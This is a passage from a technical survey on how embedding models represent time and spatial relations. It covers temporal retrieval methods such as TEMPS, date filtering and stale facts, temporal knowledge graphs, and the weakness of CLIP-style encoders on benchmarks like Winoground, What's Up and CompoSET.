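Hassani and colleagues generated about 60 million training examples, each with two phrases, their anchor dates and a label. Most come from templates such as "3 weeks ago", and the rest from dates in Wikipedia. The encoder combines the text with its anchor date, represented as 32 sine and cosine waves of the number of days since the year 1000. Similar waves bend the years into a rippled curve in word vectors, but the designers of this encoder chose its waves.

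The encoder outputs a Gaussian with many dimensions, which don't correspond to calendar days. Training requires only that pairs with higher labels get higher scores, so the model learns the formula's ranking but need not reproduce its values.

TEMPS ranks documents by a weighted average of the time score and the ordinary cosine similarity, after rescaling both to a common range for each query. Hassani and colleagues chose the weight on time separately for three benchmarks, using a fifth of each benchmark's questions, and the best value varied from 0.3 to 0.8.

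### What TEMPS gains and what it leaves unsolved

On the Nobel Prize benchmark, which Hassani and colleagues call TS-Retriever, TEMPS combined with E5 reached a recall@1 of 25.39%, compared with 19.92% for TSContriever. Its first result was relevant for 69% of questions, compared with 59% for TSContriever. Recall@1 looks low because the questions have about four relevant passages on average, and a single result can't include them all.

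E5 with TEMPS outperforms TSContriever, but much of its lead comes from E5 itself. Recall@5 was 52.7% for TSContriever, 61.2% for E5 without TEMPS and about 64.2% for E5 with TEMPS, so TEMPS supplied only about a quarter of the improvement.

TEMPS made a larger difference on TimeQA, where all the candidate passages for a question come from one Wikipedia article and differ mainly in the period they cover. E5 ranked the correct passage first for 13% of questions on its own and for 38% with TEMPS. A language model given the top five passages gave exactly the right answer to 38% of questions, up from 29% without TEMPS.

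The third benchmark, TempReason, includes questions that need date arithmetic. Adding TEMPS lowered recall@5 on this benchmark by 2 to 11 percentage points for all four embedding models tested. A version that replaced the trained encoder with SUTime, a program that finds dates by fixed rules, did better than TEMPS. On the other two benchmarks, this version did worse than using no time score. The trained encoder seems most useful when several passages match the topic and the dates are hard for rules to interpret.

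TEMPS also reduces each passage to one Gaussian. A biography that mentions 1950 and 2010 may get a broad curve that covers the decades between, even though the text has nothing about them. Passages without dates get unreliable time scores because the training data contained no such passages. References to other events, such as "before the war", are outside its scope. Matching periods also does not show whether a fact has expired, since a document about 2015 may state a rule that still applies.

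### Retraining the embedding itself

Other methods put time into the ordinary vector by retraining the embedding model, which can make it worse at other tasks. When Huynh and colleagues applied TSContriever's training method to another model, bge-m3, its score on the Nobel Prize questions fell from 59.6 to 43.8, and its score on general questions fell from 60.6 to 18.6. Training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged raised the Nobel score to 78.5 and lowered the general score only to 57.8. The damage therefore comes from how the model is retrained and is not an inevitable result of encoding time.

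Three more designs start from Contriever. *TempRetriever* (2025) combines a vector for the text with a separate vector for its date. *Temporal Information Retrieval via Time-Specifier Model Merging* (2025) trains a separate model for each time word, such as "in", "before" and "after", then merges them into one. Huynh and colleagues reserve the first 64 to 128 entries of the vector for time, and they compared the designs on the Nobel Prize questions.

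| Design | What it costs | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever without retraining | nothing extra | 21.5 |
| TSContriever's training | retraining the full model | 53.6 |
| Separate date vector | two models and a program that extracts dates | 63.0 |
| Merged time-word models | training seven models | 64.6 |
| Reserved entries | training a small set of added weights | 68.4 |

The last design still lowered Contriever's score on general questions from 25.4 to 18.0.

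### Keeping the date outside the vector

The most common repair is to store the date next to the vector as an ordinary number. *CubeGraph* (2026) defines a search in which each item has a vector and a record of its time and place. A filter accepts or rejects each record, and the search returns the nearest vectors among the accepted items. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) gives "year between 2020 and 2024" as a typical filter. This method handles order and inclusion exactly because numbers can be put in order and checked against a range.

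A date filter depends on the dates it is given. Hassani and colleagues tested a year filter on 4,306 TempReason questions that name a year. The share of questions with a correct first result rose only from 70.3% to 71.6%, because for 48% of the questions the correct passage contained no year from the relevant period.

Preferring the newest document also fails when rules change piecemeal. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university that changes its graduation requirements but keeps the old ones for students who enrolled before 2021. The document's date isn't enough to determine which rule applies, so the method dates each clause and measures how far it is in time from the date in question. The distance is 0 if that date falls within the clause's period of validity. Otherwise it is the gap to the nearest end of the period, so a clause valid from 1 January 2022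 is 200 days from a question about 15 June 2021. The method then re-sorts the search results by a combination of this distance and how well the topic matches.

Nam and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.6% in nDCG@10, but they tested on documents that a language model wrote for the purpose, with clear dates. Re-sorting also can't recover a document that the first search missed.

### Replacing facts that have expired

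Sorting by date works well for the facts in StaleBench. When Murshed took the two most similar statements and put the newer one first, the first result was current for 92.5% of questions. But the top five results contained both the old and new versions for 97% of questions, which matters if a language model reads all the results. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same first statement for every question, but only one also returned outdated versions. When the text had no dates, accuracy differed between the systems by 29.5 percentage points for one language model and 65.6 for the other.

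Outdated documents can make a model wrongly answer questions that it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports failure rates from 17% to 91%, depending on the model and on whether the subject was law, software or policy. When given up-to-date documents on 87 medical questions, every model still correctly answered the questions it had got right before.

A memory system can avoid the conflict by overwriting the old version, but it must then detect that two sentences are versions of the same fact. A system that matched full names was right 97% of the time when every sentence used them. Its accuracy fell to 17% when later sentences said "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard", and a system with a list of such short forms reached 78%. Overwriting also means the memory can't be used to answer questions about the past. Another method keeps the old statement but marks it as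 no longer valid.

Tests of these repairs can mislead if the text reveals the answer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that removing a label that marked old facts as outdated cut the accuracy of ordinary methods by up to 14 points.

### Vectors that change with time

A model can give a word or an entity different vectors at different times instead of adding dates to fixed vectors. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes one such model for historical text, which learns a separate set of word vectors for each period and then aligns the sets.

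Alignment is necessary because training fixes only how the vectors in one set relate to each other. Suppose "seed" is (2, 1) and "broadcast", which once meant scattering seed, is (1, 2). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). Their inner product is still 4, so the rotated set is just as good, but the old and new vectors for "seed" are at right angles. Without alignment, a word that never changed its meaning would seem to have changed completely. Training a separate set for each period also leaves less text to learn each one from, and it lets a word's meaning change only at the boundary between two periods.

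*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) avoids some of this by training search models for an early and a late period and mixing their weights for the years between. This does not cover years outside that range, where there is nothing to mix.

In a knowledge graph, dates turn a fact into four parts, such as (Obama, president of, United States, 2010). A natural extension of TransE, the model that represents a relation as a shift, adds a vector for the date:

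head + relation + date ≈ tail.

This fails when some facts change and others don't. Paul Kagame was president of Rwanda in both 2010 and 2018, so an exact fit requires the two years to have the same vector. Obama, president of the United States in 2010, must then have the same vector as Trump, president in 2018.

Giving every entity its own vector for each year removes the conflict but multiplies the storage. With 40,000 entities and 200 dimensions, a century of yearly vectors takes 800 million numbers instead of 8 million. Many entities have no recorded facts in most years, and years after the data ends have no vectors unless the model extrapolates.

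Even when facts are dated, a model still has to interpret words like "before" and "after" in a question. *Improving Time Sensitivity for Question Answering over Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2022) copies each training question, replaces the time word with its opposite, and trains the model to tell the two questions apart and answer them differently. This teaches order directly, but the opposites come from a fixed list, so the model gets no such training on phrases missing from the list.

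## Spatial relations in text and image embeddings

A city's coordinates describe one item and are the same in every text, so a model can learn them from all its training text about the city. "The cup is left of the plate" relates two objects in one scene and can become false when somebody moves the cup. Swapping the two nouns reverses the relation, which also depends on viewpoint, since a person across the table sees the cup on the right. An embedding model could place every city in the right country and still give "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" nearly the same vector.

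Ralev and colleagues found that text embeddings trained for search tend to do this. Most research on spatial relations uses images, because a photograph shows which of two captions is true.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an image–text encoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an image into a vector and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. A search engine can therefore rank images by their cosine similarity to a typed query.

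OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images by contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, computes the cosine between every image embedding and every caption embedding, and adjusts the model to raise the cosines of the N matching pairs relative to all the others (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*).

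Suppose a batch contains photographs with these four captions:

- a mug on a table
- a dog in the snow
- a red bus crossing a bridge
- two children playing chess

The networks only need to detect a mug or a table to match the first photograph with its caption. The word "on" and the word order make no difference, because no other caption mentions either object. Order would matter only if the batch also included a caption such as "a table on a mug".

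The training penalises a model very little for ignoring word order, as an example with made-up cosines shows. Suppose the model gives each image a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with every other caption. CLIP multiplies cosines by about 100 before softmax turns them into probabilities, so in a batch of 32,768 the right caption gets a probability of 99%. If an image's caption is "a mug on a table" and the batch also contains "a table on a mug", the two captions tie and each gets about 50%. The penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the right caption's probability, rises from 0.01 to 0.70 for that image. But if only one image in 10,000 has a reordered caption in its batch, the average penalty rises by 0.00007.

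Real captions rarely describe how objects are arranged. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train an open version of CLIP, and found words such as "under" or "left of" in only 0.2% of captions. These words can also be ambiguous, since "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture.

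Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how well a model can match images and captions without word order by shuffling all the words in the captions of 5,000 photographs. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the images, compared with 50% for the normal captions and almost 0% for random guessing. They conclude that treating a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection, works well for the matching task and therefore for contrastive training. The drop from 50% to 34% shows that CLIP makes some use of order.

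### The first tests

Three tests published in 2022 and 2023 made the problem widely known. The first, *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), contains 400 pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, and a photograph for each caption. In one pair, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. The strictest measure, the group score, counts a pair as correct only if both matching combinations of caption and photograph have higher similarity scores than both mismatched ones. Random scores achieve this one time in six.

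Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test called ARO. One part has 23,937 cases in which a model must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

For What's Up, Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs of pairs of household objects, with each pair in four positions. For each photograph, a model must choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. It can't succeed by guessing the usual arrangement, because some arrangements are unusual, such as a mug under a table or a dog on top of one.

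The table gives the percentage of correct answers in these early studies. CLIP is the same small version in each.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 16.7 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 85.5 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 59 | 73 | not measured |
| What's Up | 25 | 31 | 48 | 100 |

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether image vectors form parallelograms, as "king" and "queen" do with "man" and "woman". If they did, "mug on table" minus "mug under table" plus "bowl under table" would be closer to "bowl on table" than to the bowl's other three positions. This held for 9% of such analogies across four versions of CLIP, compared with 61% when the photographs differed in colour instead of position. Guessing would give 25%. The score could be below 25% if the two mug photographs have almost the same vector, because the sum would then still be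 close to "bowl under table".

### What harder captions repaired

One remedy is to add nearly correct captions, called hard negatives, to the training batches, so that ignoring word order increases the training loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verbs, and added similar images to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, averaged 80% on ARO's relations, compared with 59% for CLIP.

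Results varied widely between relations. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% for "on" and from 47% to 99% for "wearing", but fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". For "to the left of" and "to the right of", it stayed near chance, going from 49% to 50%. These two relations make up about 65% of the test cases, but the average gives every relation equal weight.

Much of the gain may come from language alone. "The shirt is wearing the man" is absurd, so a model can learn to reject it without using the image. But "the cup is left of the plate" and its reverse are equally plausible, so a model needs the image to choose between them. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Readout Blindness* by pairing captions with unrelated images. On one test of who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5, a model that combines an image encoder with a language model, scored 93% with matching images and 89% with unrelated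 ones.

Training on swapped prepositions did not work either. Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 4 million captions with prepositions, each paired with a version that had the opposite preposition. The model gave both versions about the same probability, and its score on What's Up fell from 31% to 29%.

### Image–text encoders in 2026

Newer encoders have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested nine families of encoders, including Google's more recent SigLIP 2, on photographs in which one object is left or right of another. All scored between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, both trained on hard negatives, did no better than the rest.

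Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested a wider range of changes with 1,776 pairs of generated images. The two images in a pair show the same scene and differ in one detail, such as a colour, a count or an object's position. All 22 encoders had group scores below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%. NegCLIP scored 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for the version of CLIP it was trained from. Changes of position were among the hardest.

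A fixed bias towards one caption can push an encoder's group score below chance, even if the encoder hasn't learned the relations backwards. Suppose caption A has a cosine of 0.30 with its own image and 0.31 with the other, while caption B has 0.29 with its own image and 0.28 with the other. Both images match caption A better, so the encoder fails the group test although it is right about one image. Such a bias could explain why 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours, though Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically favour the wrong combination. They did find a caption bias on What's Up, where CLIP chose correctly for 92% of the photographs with "on" but only 22% of those with "under".

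### What each vector contains before the comparison

When cosine similarity picks the right caption at close to chance, the image vector may lack the arrangement, the caption vector may lack it, or both may contain it in forms that don't match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) distinguished between these explanations for colours, using images of two coloured shapes with captions such as "yellow sphere and red cube". CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped, such as "red sphere and yellow cube", only 58% of the time.

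They then trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors to predict which of eight colours a given shape had. On combinations that were not in the training data, the probes were 96% accurate for image vectors and 100% for caption vectors. Both kinds of vector therefore record which colour belongs to which shape. Accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, while accuracy for captions stayed above 80%.

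The two networks store this information in different directions. The weights of the image probes and the caption probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore multiplied the caption vector by a matrix before comparing it with the image vector, which gives the same kind of score as the bilinear model RESCAL. They trained only this matrix, and CLIP then chose the right caption 95% of the time.

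Spatial relations were harder to recover. Training the table on ordinary captioned images, with hard negatives that shuffled nouns and adjectives, left the score on What's Up at 31%. After training on half of the What's Up data, the table scored 54% on the other half. On COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with two possible captions each, the same procedure raised the score from 47% to 64%.

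The vectors therefore contain some spatial information that the cosine misses, but a linear map recovers much less of it than of the colour information. Koishigarina and colleagues did not probe images and captions separately for spatial relations, so their results don't show whether the image vector or the caption vector lacks the rest. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) suggests it is the image vector, noting that images of the same objects in different layouts can have nearly identical vectors.

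### Models that read every patch

CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into a grid of square patches, computes a vector for each patch, and combines these vectors into one. Li and colleagues studied the patch vectors and first proved that some ways of comparing patches with words can never detect direction, however good the vectors are.

An example picture is four patches wide, with the cup on the left and the plate on the right. The made-up weights show how strongly each patch matches each word.

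| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| plate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Adding the best match score for each word gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for both "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup". Multi-vector search can confuse "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog" for the same reason. Measuring the distance between the cup and the plate doesn't help, because it is the same in both directions. To distinguish left from right, the score has to change sign when the objects swap places.

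Li and colleagues' method, ADR, computes each object's average position. For the cup it is 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.4, and for the plate it is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.5. The difference, 1.4 − 3.5 = −2.1, is negative, so the cup is on the left. With CLIP's patches and no further training, ADR classified 90% of the left/right photographs correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder retains the direction but the usual score doesn't reveal it. However, ADR takes each patch's coordinates from its place in the grid and uses a fixed rule to determine which relation the caption expresses. Its success shows that the patch vectors identify the objects, but ADR could succeed without any vector encoding a position or the meaning of "left".

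Models that answer questions about images also receive the patch vectors. A language model reads them as tokens together with the question, so attention can compare one patch with another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers Li and colleagues measured. The images in the What's Up column show an object on, under, left of or right of a piece of furniture. VSR pairs photographs with statements about spatial relations, and Li and colleagues used the statements about horizontal relations.

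| System | Left/right | COCO-spatial | What's Up | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| CLIP, one vector per image | 50 | 45 | 27 | 54 |
| SigLIP 2, one vector per image | 50 | 49 | 29 | 55 |
| SigLIP 2 patches with ADR | 92 | 97 | 74 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.5, answering questions | 66 | 66 | 44 | 64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, answering questions | 90 | 96 | 99 | 88 |

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026, has nearly solved the What's Up photographs that 2023 models failed on. LLaVA-1.5 also reads every patch but scores far lower, so reading every patch is not enough. When Qwen was given unrelated images, its accuracy fell to about 50% on every column except What's Up, so its answers depend on the image and not just on which caption is plausible.

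CompoSET remains harder. On 200 sampled pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, about three times the best encoder's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. None of the three was the strongest model available when the study appeared in October 2026.

There is also evidence that such models use the spatial information in their hidden states. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on What's Up photographs, amplifying the direction a probe had found for a spatial relation corrected most of the models' wrong answers, including those about "front" and "behind". Amplifying random directions corrected far fewer.

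As in text search, a model that reads the question and the image patches together has to run again for every question-image pair. ADR needs about 6% as much arithmetic as Qwen and lets a search engine compute the patch vectors in advance, but the engine still has to store and compare hundreds of vectors per image.

### Building coordinates into a vector

If the coordinates are known, a designer can write them into a vector directly. The usual method represents a position by sines and cosines of several wavelengths. The first transformer, published in 2017, encoded the positions of words in this way, and the time encoder in TEMPS does the same with dates. For a picture 16 patches wide, a code for the horizontal position x could be

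(sin(2πx/32), cos(2πx/32), sin(2πx/4), cos(2πx/4)).

The short wavelength separates neighbouring patches clearly but gives patches 3, 7, 11 and 15 the same two numbers. The long wavelength distinguishes those four. A second set of waves can encode vertical position.

The inner product of two such codes depends only on how far apart the positions are, so nearby patches have similar codes. This also makes it symmetric. With the long wavelength alone, a cup at position 3 has the code (0.56, 0.83) and a plate at position 10 has (0.92, −0.38). Their inner product is 0.20 in either order, which doesn't reveal which object is on the left. The combination

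sin(2πx/32) cos(2πy/32) − cos(2πx/32) sin(2πy/32) = sin(2π(x − y)/32)

is −0.98 for the cup relative to the plate and 0.98 for the plate relative to the cup. Its sign is correct for every pair of positions in the picture, because they are always less than half a wavelength apart. The knowledge graph model ComplEx can compute the same quantity, apart from the sign, with a relation whose value is i.

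A designed code therefore makes position readable and preserves its structure, but it doesn't attach positions to objects. If a network adds the position code to each object's vector and then averages the results, the average doesn't preserve which object is where, just as averaging word vectors with added role codes doesn't preserve which word has which role.

Giving a network position information does not ensure that it uses it. CLIP's image encoder adds a position code to every patch, as Thrush and colleagues note, but CLIP still scores at chance on left and right.

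The code also measures left and right from the viewer's point of view. Some of ADR's errors on VSR come from statements that describe the scene from an object's point of view. To judge whether a bicycle is on a driver's left, a system also has to work out which way the driver is facing.
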